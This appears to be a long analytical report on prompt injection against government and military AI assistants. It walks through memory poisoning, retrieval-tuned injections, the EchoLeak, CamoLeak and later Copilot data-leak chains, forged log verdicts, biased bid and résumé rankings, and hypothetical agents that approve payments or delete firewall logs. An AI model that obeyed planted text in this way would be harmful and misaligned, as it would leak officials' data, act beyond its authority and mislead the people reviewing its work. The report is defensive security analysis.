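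The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one, and agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The guidance does not test how often such an attack would work.

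In systems with several agents, the output of one becomes the input of another. The agencies again describe a hypothetical case, in which a bad tool reply spreads from agent to agent, but the Gemini experiments provide a real example. Google had kept each specialised agent's context private, and only a central "orchestrator" could start another agent. But the orchestrator still had to read the calendar agent's output, which included a hostile meeting title, and Gemini then used its home-control agent to open the windows of an apartment. Restricting which agents can start others therefore doesn't help much if the central agent reads the output of all the others.

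### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An injection can persist beyond the conversation in which it arrived, because many assistants save facts and preferences about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which an imported note contains an instruction to name a certain company as the recipient of future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and in a later session it produces a routine summary that matches the user's request except that it names the wrong recipient.

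Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often this works when the attacker controls only a document or web page and can't see the user's memory. The attack has to get through three stages, so

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The table gives the results for false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files. In this version of the test, the model itself decided what to save. "Related" means the user's later request was on the same topic as the false memory.

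| Model | Saved | Retrieved (related / unrelated) | Used once retrieved (related / unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% / 13% | 79% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% / 13% | 89% / 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% / 14% | 60% / 6% |

Across the six models tested, the complete attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time when the later request was related, and at most 5% of the time when it wasn't. Claude did well mainly because it rarely saved the false memory. Once the memory was stored, Claude used it more than half the time. False preferences and beliefs were easier to plant. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them and Claude saved 64.2%.

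The models tested are no longer the newest, and the results depend heavily on the software around them. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with other companies' document handling and memory tools, so its rate in ChatGPT Mil could be quite different. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 worked on each.

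*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar problem in two agents, with attacks succeeding about 50% of the time on average. Agents that wrote and read memories more readily were easier to attack, and the agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they had come from.

According to Microsoft, most assistants have a settings page where users can view and delete saved memories. But a false entry can look like a preference the user once expressed, and the document that created it may be gone by the time the user checks.

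Hostile text can keep affecting an assistant even without a memory feature. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) observes that a hostile calendar entry can act again when the user asks about the calendar, though not every time. By inference, a hostile file left in one of GenAI.mil's persistent projects could affect every conversation in which the assistant consults it.

### What the attacker has to get right

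Many experiments begin with the hostile text already in the context. In practice, an assistant with access to 50,000 emails reads only a few of them for any one question. Retrieval software commonly uses an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then compares the user's question $q$ with each stored document $d$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

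Only the highest-scoring documents, perhaps the top five, go into the context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 11 standard document collections. Hostile text not adapted for retrieval never reached the model in response to natural questions.

An automated search found a short string of words that, when placed in front of hostile text, raised the text's retrieval score enough for the software to retrieve it nearly every time. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question. In a system of several agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model, a single email prepared this way led to the theft of login keys in more than 80% of trials. The attacker must still guess roughly what the user will ask and have access to the embedding model. Both are easier with a commercial product than with a system whose components an agency keeps secret.

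The text must also survive processing. A parser that extracts only visible text will drop a white-on-white line. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory software may summarise, filter or rewrite what it saves. The attack can still work if the text's meaning survives.

Finally, the instruction has to suit the task. The steep drop for unrelated requests in the memory experiments is one sign of this. Watson and colleagues also found that instructions to leave something out worked 78% of the time in quality-control reports but only 27% in maintenance orders. A contractor who knows that an official will ask for a summary of a report is in a much better position than a stranger who hopes the assistant will find a file.

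### Material that officials have to read

Attackers often don't need a government assistant to find their text, because officials can't choose who writes to them and may give it the material themselves. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a US Special Operations Command solicitation telling bidders that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check that they met the requirements and highlight strengths and weaknesses, with humans making all final judgments. A bidder who reads the notice knows who will receive the proposal and what the assistant will probably do with it.

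Other evaluators may be using AI without telling bidders, according to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026). Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that a losing bidder has sued, alleging that an evaluation contained invented references to its proposal that nobody had checked. The Army declined to comment on the litigation. The alleged errors are the AI system's own, and nobody has claimed that there was an injection. If the allegation is true, the same evaluators could also have missed a summary distorted by an injection.

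Bidders who hide instructions in a proposal may have to explain them later, because they sign the proposal and the agency keeps it on file. Someone who comments on a proposed regulation under a false name risks much less. The Environmental Protection Agency has said it may use AI to help read and respond to public comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a possible attack in which five people answer a question about Scottish independence, and one answer instructs the model to argue for one side in what should be a consensus statement.

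The evidence is uneven across the kinds of material that officials receive:

| Material | Who writes it | Basis for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | Companies, under their own names | Tests on made-up vendor documents |
| Public comments | Anyone, possibly under a false name | Agencies' use of AI is documented; the attack is inferred from similar settings |
| Citizens' letters | Anyone | Inference from tests on consumer email |
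| Foreign media | Publishers, some under state control, and commenters | Inference from tests on web pages |
| Captured documents | An adversary, perhaps expecting their capture | Inference from tests on other documents |

### Closed and classified networks

A classified network has no direct connection to the public internet, which removes the easiest routes for hostile text. An outsider can't email an assistant there or send its user a calendar invitation, and the assistant can't fetch a live web page. But analysts need foreign news, contractors' reports and captured files alongside their secret material, so staff routinely copy such documents into the network. Whether hostile text would survive the copying can only be inferred.

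Transfer checks built to find malware probably wouldn't detect hostile text. A malware scanner looks for known malicious code, active content such as macros and scripts, and files disguised as another type. A sentence telling an assistant to leave out a paragraph is ordinary text in a valid document, so it fits none of these categories.

Stricter checks rebuild the file. Software can turn each page into an image and read the words back from it, which removes white-on-white text, metadata and comments. Bicakci proposes a similar check for grant applications. Software would keep only the human-readable text, remove invisible characters, flag phrases that resemble instructions and record what it found. The proposal includes no test results, and Bicakci calls prompt injection an open-ended problem. An instruction in normal type on page 140 of a captured manual would survive the removal of hidden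 text. Only the flagging could catch it, and adaptive attackers have beaten such filters most of the time.

Once inside, the document may sit in a library next to reports from trusted sources, where any cleared user's assistant could retrieve it years later. Users may also be less suspicious of what they find there because outsiders can't log in. A cleared insider could write to the library directly.

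A closed network limits the adversary considerably. An assistant there would have difficulty sending stolen data out, although an injected instruction to omit a unit's location from a summary doesn't require an outside connection. The adversary also can't see whether an attempt failed, though practising on another copy of the same model would partly make up for this.

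## What data an injected assistant can expose

An assistant can leak private data through prompt injection only if it reads text that an attacker wrote, has access to the data, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLM security, named the combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose the hidden line in the contractor's report is an instruction to find the official's notes on rival bidders and send them to the contractor. If the assistant never opens files from outside, it never receives the instruction. If it opens the report but can't reach the official's mail or other files, it may obey but will find no notes to send. If it can read the notes but has no way to send data out, it may put them in the summary, where only the official sees them and the contractor learns nothing.

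An office assistant reads incoming mail and the user's files, so it normally meets two of the conditions from the start. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, says only the outward channel is "realistically enforceable". Software outside the model can block a connection with a fixed rule, whereas training only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions. Training does help, and *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* on Willison's blog describes a 2026 challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 without extracting its secret. Willison still advises against relying on training where an injection could do irreversible damage.

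An injected assistant can leak data through a function that seems only to fetch images or web pages, even if it has no permission to send anything. To load an image or page, software requests an address from a server, and whoever runs the server can read the whole address, including any stolen text the assistant has written into it.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Aim Labs' own account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study based largely on that account.

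The attacker needed only an employee's email address. The attacker's email carried no malware, and its instructions read like a request to a human colleague, so it got past Microsoft's injection filter. It also covered many ordinary office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when answering an unrelated question. The employee only had to ask Copilot about their work at some later point, without clicking on anything.

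Copilot then retrieved the email along with the employee's own material and followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive item in its context and put that text into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links from answers missed one way of writing them, so the employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The Copilot page allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the stolen text to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

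The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, which included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, shared team sites and Teams chats. One question brings in only a few of the documents the employee could open, but those documents concern something the employee is working on, which makes them a good target for a spy.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, "critical", at 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, rated it "high", at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) sets out both calculations. In both, the attacker needs no account and no help from the user, and the loss of confidentiality is high. Only Microsoft's score also includes some loss of integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component.

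Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its notice on 11 June. It said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cyber agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it targeted a real product, though it had no known victims. Customers would have had trouble checking for exploitation themselves, because the stolen text would have left through a Microsoft service and the browser's request would have looked like ordinary Microsoft traffic.

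Researchers knew about leaks through links and images before EchoLeak. Rehberger reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak added the ability to work without a click.

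### Later Copilot flaws

The Defense News article mentions two later flaws in "Copilot" but doesn't specify which Microsoft product had them. According to Embrace The Red, more than 80 Microsoft products use that name.

Caspi's company found the flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that an outsider could hide a comment in a proposed code change. When a programmer asked the assistant about the change, it searched the programmer's private code and spelled out what it found as a row of invisible images, which the browser loaded. In one demonstration, the attack exposed the description of an unfixed security hole. GitHub closed the leak in August 2025 by turning off images in the chat. The case is good evidence for how such leaks work, but it involved source code, not an official's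 mail.

The other flaw is almost certainly one that Adam Logue found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. BeyondMachines published an advisory on it, *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams*, in October 2025. According to a summary on daily.dev, instructions in an Excel file made Copilot collect recent emails and put them in the link behind a fake login button. The data was sent only if the user clicked the button. Microsoft's fix stopped users from interacting with such content in diagrams.

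The closest 2026 counterpart to EchoLeak is CVE-2026-24299, which Rehberger reported in October 2025 and Microsoft fixed on 5 March 2026. In his demonstration, a user opened a hostile shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then searched the user's mailbox for a particular email and put its text into the address of a font, which a preview pane tried to load. The attacker could choose what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak took the most sensitive item already in its context.

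Rehberger also combined this leak with the memory attacks described earlier. A document the user asked Copilot to summarise planted a false preference in Copilot's memory, and Copilot then sent out any password the user pasted into a later conversation. An injection can therefore expose data the user doesn't yet have when the hostile text arrives. Microsoft reported fixing this in December 2025. In April 2026 its documentation still stated that changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log.

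Another flaw, SearchLeak, required one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security firm Varonis found it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) scores it at 6.5 and lists no exploitation. Microsoft's ratings match those the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak except for the required click, which lowers the score by one point.

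| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | How the data left | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Image | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) |
| CamoLeak | GitHub Copilot Chat | Ask about a code change | Row of invisible images | 9.6 (Legit Security) |
| Logue's flaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a fake login button | Link | – |
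| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Type anything with a hostile document open | Font | – |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | Image, loaded before a safety step | 6.5 (Microsoft) |

After each fix blocked one way of extracting data, researchers looked for another. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had the same difficulty. Anthropic had restricted the addresses that Claude's page-fetching tool could visit, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes a website built by Ayush Paul that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following links that spelled them out letter by letter. Anthropic later removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

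Some leaks don't pass through the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research function when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. The request came from the service's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer and office network could miss it. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims. An agency that lets staff use a similar function on GenAI.mil would have to rely on the provider's logs as well as its own.

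### Whether government editions were affected

Microsoft sells US government customers separate editions of 365 Copilot. One runs in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), another in GCC High, for customers with stricter security requirements, and a third in a Department of Defense environment at IL5.

Only the GCC edition of Copilot was in general use while EchoLeak was open, because Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the other two editions launched. GCC customers got Copilot in December 2024, according to Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*. The Pentagon's edition followed on 14 August 2025, when Carlson (2025) announced it for Microsoft in *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*. Jones (2025) announced the GCC High edition on 1 December in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*.

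It is not publicly known whether the GCC edition had the flaw. The vulnerability record names only "Microsoft 365 Copilot". One small clue that the editions share code is an address under ic.gov, the US intelligence community's domain, in the list of approved image sources that Ravia copied from the Copilot web page. Shared code would make shared flaws more likely, but the address doesn't show that the GCC edition was vulnerable.

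The later flaws are harder to rule out for the government editions. The leak Rehberger found stayed open for more than six months after the Pentagon's edition launched. But he also found that the rules on outside addresses varied with where Copilot was running, so a leak that worked in the commercial edition might have failed in a government one. SearchLeak used Copilot's search feature, which Jones had promised to GCC High customers for the first half of 2026. Microsoft's June notice doesn't identify which editions had the flaw.

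Microsoft's assurance to Defense News covered customers in "defense and national security", but in the quoted statement the company didn't say whether their editions had contained these flaws. An agency can't easily find out for itself, because Microsoft fixes the flaws on its own servers. In its notice for another 2026 flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft likewise tells customers that they don't need to do anything.

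### What is in reach in an office

Microsoft 365 Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it. In Taler's words, an attacker who controls it "effectively inherits the victim's access" without logging in. The assistant can't open a file that the official can't open, but few officials know everything they're allowed to open. Someone may have shared a folder with the whole organisation to save time, or a team site may still admit people who left the project years ago. The official never looks in those places, so the excess access may have gone unnoticed, but an assistant searches them whenever they seem relevant to a question.

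The amount of searchable material is growing. By July 2026, the Pentagon's edition of Copilot had "connectors", which bring content from other data sources into the same search index, according to Microsoft's *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026). A connector can make an old database much easier for officials to use, but if its permissions are too loose, an injected assistant can search that database just as easily.

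The prompts officials type are also valuable to attackers. A request to improve the talking points for a base closure reveals that someone is considering the closure, even if no stored document mentions it. Ravia lists the entire chat history among the data that EchoLeak could expose. If an assistant keeps memories or projects between conversations, an attacker may also reach work from weeks earlier. SearchLeak could retrieve security codes and password reset links from a victim's email, which an attacker could use to take over other accounts.

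TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reports a related warning about GenAI.mil from Joshua Copeland, a cybersecurity expert at Tulane University. He said that anyone who compromises a user's workstation or access card now also gets "a powerful AI console", which might have access to internal material and could summarise stolen data. His scenario begins with a stolen login rather than an injection, but either attacker can use the assistant to search for data.

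Harmless items can also become sensitive when someone combines them. Suppose an official can open a unit's leave calendar, a fuel order, a hotel booking and the maintenance schedule of a foreign airfield. None of these is classified, but together they may reveal when and where the unit will deploy. US Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something the individual items don't.

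Ordinary permission checks won't catch an assistant combining information from several documents, because they apply to one document at a time and the official is entitled to open each of them. Someone who steals a mailbox has to sort through thousands of messages, but an attacker who injects an instruction can have the assistant do the sorting and send only the conclusion. A date and the name of an airfield fit in a web address, so even a very limited way to send data out is enough. If the combined information is Secret, an assistant at IL5 has created Secret information on a system accredited only for unclassified work, even if nothing leaves it.

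### Read-only access at IL5 and IL6

One common precaution is to let an assistant read data but not change it. F5 argues in *IL5/6 won't save you* (2025) that read-only access doesn't make an assistant safe, even inside an IL5 or IL6 environment. F5 sells network security products, including a gateway that it presents as part of the solution. The paper's examples include a line planted in a résumé and a student who got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. None of the examples involves data leaving a defence system.

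EchoLeak supports F5's main point much better. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, note that Copilot could read the employee's emails and files but could not send email on its own. The data got out anyway. The National Vulnerability Database, which has no commercial interest, judged that the attacker could read a great deal but change nothing, rating the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as none.

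An assistant with read-only access to files can still expose data through what a browser does with its answer or what a web search sends to the search engine. Microsoft ships Copilot Chat in GCC High with web lookups off by default, to help keep sensitive government information inside the protected environment (Microsoft, 2025). The precaution makes sense even without an attacker, because an ordinary search query can contain sensitive words.

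F5 is therefore right about IL5 systems that take in outside material and can connect to outside addresses. Read-only access prevents an injected assistant from altering records, but not from sending data out. IL5 accreditation doesn't necessarily prevent that either, since GenAI.mil launched at IL5 with a link to Google Search.

In its argument about IL6, F5 writes that even a read-only model "inside the most secure enclave" can leak information, but it doesn't explain who would receive it. On a properly closed network, the last step of EchoLeak would fail because the browser couldn't reach the attacker's server, directly or through another service. The missing connection would give the same protection if the assistant could edit files.

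Some data leaves closed networks through approved transfers, such as when staff release a report to an ally. An injected assistant could hide a stolen paragraph in such a report, and a reviewer might approve it without noticing. This route is an inference from how hidden text works, and an attacker would also need access to the released file. The file-rebuilding checks described earlier would remove the hidden paragraph, but not a sensitive detail in a plausible visible sentence.

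### Leaks to colleagues

Caspi compared an injected assistant in an organisation that uses Ask Sage to an insider who is "sitting in one room" and can't carry anything out. A closed network confines an assistant in much the same way, but information can still leak between people who use the network. On a Secret network, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", which means that their duties require the particular information. The assistant causes a leak if it puts information where a colleague without that need can read it.

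Suppose an analyst without access to the plans for an operation hides an instruction in a background paper and sends the paper to a planner who has access. When the planner asks an assistant to turn the paper into a briefing for a wider group that includes the analyst, the assistant follows the instruction and adds details from the planner's restricted folder. The assistant has read hostile text, reached private data and sent it to someone who shouldn't have it, all within the network. The planner might notice the extra details if they are in visible text, but probably not if they are in hidden text.

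Håkon Måløy has demonstrated a prompt injection that copies itself between documents in Copilot for Word. Willison describes how hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the document the user was drafting and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then pass them to other documents, even without the attacker's original. Måløy's instructions copied themselves rather than restricted data, but the same method could plausibly copy a restricted paragraph from one file to the next. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before the details were published, and Willison reported in July 2026 that no mitigation covered the full class of attack.

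A custom agent may expose data without an injection. If an officer loads restricted documents into an agent and shares it with the whole unit, a colleague may be able to get their contents just by asking. The colleague gets only what they could already open if the software checks the permissions of the person asking, but if it checks only the officer's permissions, everyone who uses the agent can read what the officer loaded. Blocking outside connections doesn't prevent this, because the colleague is an authorised user of the network.

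## What an injected assistant can do or distort

An injected agent can leak data and use its tools to change records, send messages or approve payments. An assistant without such tools can still mislead an official who acts on its answer.

### Unauthorised actions

In May 2026 guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance describe two hypothetical cases of this kind. In the procurement case mentioned earlier, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors. For its staff's convenience, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent goes into service. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and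 approve payments without setting off an alert.

This harm was possible because the agent could both edit contracts and approve payments. An agent that could only read contracts and draft payment requests would have been far less useful to the attacker. The tool was low-risk on its own, but the agent connected it to the finance system. The audit log looks legitimate because it accurately records that the procurement agent approved a payment under its own valid identity, which the agent does every day. It doesn't show that an attacker prompted the approval, and the agencies expect this to delay detection.

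In the other case, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The harmful permission is write access to logs as well as software, since installing a patch never requires deleting firewall records. The agent also acted without considering whether the insider had the right to ask.

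The agencies mention legitimate-looking audit logs only for the procurement agent, but the same problem probably applies here. If the system attributes the deletion to the patching agent, the deletion will look like maintenance by an account that changes files all day. The deleted firewall logs might have revealed what the insider was hiding.

The procurement attacker has to break into a tool first, and the attacker in the patching case is an insider who can already give the agent orders. Indirect injection, which places hostile text in a document the agent reads, could remove the need for a break-in or insider access. A vendor could put an instruction in an invoice, which a procurement agent has to read to do its job. An outsider might reach the patching agent through a support ticket or update notes, if the agent reads them.

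The organisation could stop the insider by having software reject requests from anyone outside the IT group, but this check would not stop indirect injection. If the hostile line is in a support ticket, the request comes from a genuine administrator who asked only for the patch, so it passes the check. The audit log may then attribute the deletion to that administrator.

The US armed forces are working on software for similar jobs, though the public descriptions don't go nearly as far as the agencies' scenarios. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI to help draft routine contract language. An attacker would gain much less from an assistant that drafts clauses than from one that approves payments. Army Cyber Command's work is closer to the patching case. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that the command was building a workforce of agents to help run,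 defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Army was also about to award the first contracts under Project Griffin, for agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond autonomously. Such an agent would need some power to intervene, and it would read records that intruders had partly written.

### Distorted summaries

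If an official acts on an assistant's answer, an attacker can do harm just by changing the answer. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, listed several ways to do this, including making the assistant give false summaries, spread disinformation the attacker chose, or hide particular emails or documents from the user. Researchers have since measured some of these effects.

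In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested an LLM assistant that helps analysts watch a network for intrusions. The assistant reads security logs, which include text an intruder chooses, such as the requested web address or attempted username. An intruder can therefore put an instruction to the assistant in the same request that carries the attack. For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added an injection to each attack entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, then classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response.

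Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Imitating the end of the log entry and adding a forged verdict worked much better, as did a fake message from a security administrator. The table shows how often the forged verdict distorted a summary and how often the fake message got an attack labelled harmless.

| Defence | Forged verdict: summary distorted | Fake administrator: attack labelled harmless |
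|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 75% | 15% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 27% | 22% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of answers | 38% | 33% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points. Most of the distorted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. Pandey and Bhujang think summaries are more vulnerable because the model has to decide which evidence matters and what to omit. Even when the model could only choose among prewritten summaries, it often chose a reassuring one.

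An analyst could lose time to a false summary while the intruder was still inside the network. The test used one old model and synthetic logs, so it is hard to infer how often this would happen with a current model. The attackers in the test also couldn't see the results and use them to improve their text. Doing so would probably have raised the rates.

### Biased rankings and false evidence

A company bidding for a contract is in a similar position to a job applicant whose résumé is ranked by an LLM. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten made-up candidates for an IT support job, and added one sentence to one candidate's résumé. In some runs the sentence only praised the candidate, and in others it was an instruction to rate the candidate above everyone else.

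When all ten candidates had the same experience, adding either the sentence of praise or the instruction moved the résumé up about four places on DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect was smaller on GPT-4o-mini, where praise moved it up 0.6 places on average and the instruction 2.4.

The researchers then mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had only five. They conclude that an injection can "occasionally" put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one, but this seems to understate the result on DeepSeek, where the instruction raised a weaker candidate by 6.5 places on average. In a field of ten, that candidate must have finished at 3.5 or better on average, ahead of at least 6.5 others. Only four of the others were equally weak, so the candidate must have beaten at least two of the five stronger ones on average.

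The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated, and on DeepSeek it almost disappeared when about 80% cheated. That does little to protect an agency, because most bidders probably won't cheat and the one who does gets the full benefit. Bids that all meet the requirements may also be close in quality, like the ten equal résumés. But bids are much longer than these résumés, and evaluators also weigh price and past performance, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

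Tests on scientific peer review show that an assistant can give a distorted verdict alongside an accurate summary. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), most models accepted every paper when the injected text favoured acceptance and none when it favoured rejection, but their summaries hardly changed. An evaluator who checked such a summary against the paper might find it accurate and wrongly trust the recommendation too. But the researchers compared only the overall meaning of the summaries, which could easily miss one omitted warning. *ChatGPT* (2025), a test of ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini-Pro and a third model, also reports that hidden text in manuscripts raised review scores.

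An injected assistant could add a false item that looks well sourced to an intelligence digest. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injections made commercial LLMs give simulated patients unsafe advice in 102 of 108 trials, including 33 of the 36 with the greatest potential for harm, such as those where the model recommended drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. One of the two attack methods supplied fake research and treatment guidelines. A hostile web page could similarly give an assistant made-up reports of troop movements, which the digest might then cite beside genuine ones. These would be even harder to check if the analyst couldn't read the language of the original.

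None of these experiments used a military task. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that one injection could spread through AI systems that several armed forces share, but this is a theoretical argument. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests models on military decisions, but for legal and moral risks rather than prompt injection. The civilian results make it likely that injected text could distort military advice too, but they can't show how often the distorted advice would get past an experienced staff officer.

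### What a human reviewer can see

Human review is much better suited to catching an assistant's bad actions than its bad advice. Yet officials often answer concerns about military AI by saying that a person remains in charge. Eubank said that all his command's work with agents was "safeguarded with a human in the loop".

Suppose an injected procurement agent asks an official to approve a payment to a supplier's new bank account. The official can see the amount and the account, and can phone the supplier before approving the payment. But if an assistant summarizes a contractor's report and leaves out the missed deadlines, every sentence the official sees may be true. The official would have to read the full report to notice the omission, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A false statement is somewhat easier to catch because the official has a claim to check.

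Human review of an agent's actions can also fail. An official may judge a payment by the agent's explanation of it, which the hostile text can also influence. The Five Eyes agencies point out that agents may work faster than people can monitor them, and want designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

There is little evidence about how often officials check an assistant's answers against the source. *Not what you've signed up for* suggested that people might check facts less often when a chatbot can search the web, but offered no data. Eubank said that "the humans are checking their work" every day, without saying how many outputs they checked or how many errors they found. The losing bidder in the Army contract dispute mentioned earlier alleges that evaluators failed to check invented references, but a single allegation does not show how often officials check.

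Checking a random sample of answers would be more likely to expose an attacker who distorts many answers than one who distorts a single important one. Suppose officials compare one summary in ten with its source and always notice a distortion when they do. An attacker who needs to distort only one summary has a 90% chance of escaping notice, while one who distorts 20 has only about a 12% chance, since all 20 must go unchecked. Real reviewers will also overlook some distortions even when they have the source in front of them.

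Army Cyber Command plans to give agents more autonomy gradually, as they demonstrate that they can do the work. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, which should show up during supervised use. A good record is weaker evidence that an agent can resist injection, because it could handle thousands of harmless logs correctly and still follow the first hostile instruction it reads. The record would be much stronger evidence if the trial had included attempts to hijack the agent, but Eubank's published remarks don't mention any.

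### Agent Network

The Pentagon also wants agents to help plan and direct military operations. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memorandum that lists seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, aims to develop agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

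The memorandum set a six-month deadline for each project's first demonstration and called for new AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It also ordered officials to give AI systems access to more data and to remove "blockers", including some in testing and certification. It told leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what its developers or operators intend. The memorandum doesn't mention prompt injection, which could make even a well-behaved agent serve an adversary.

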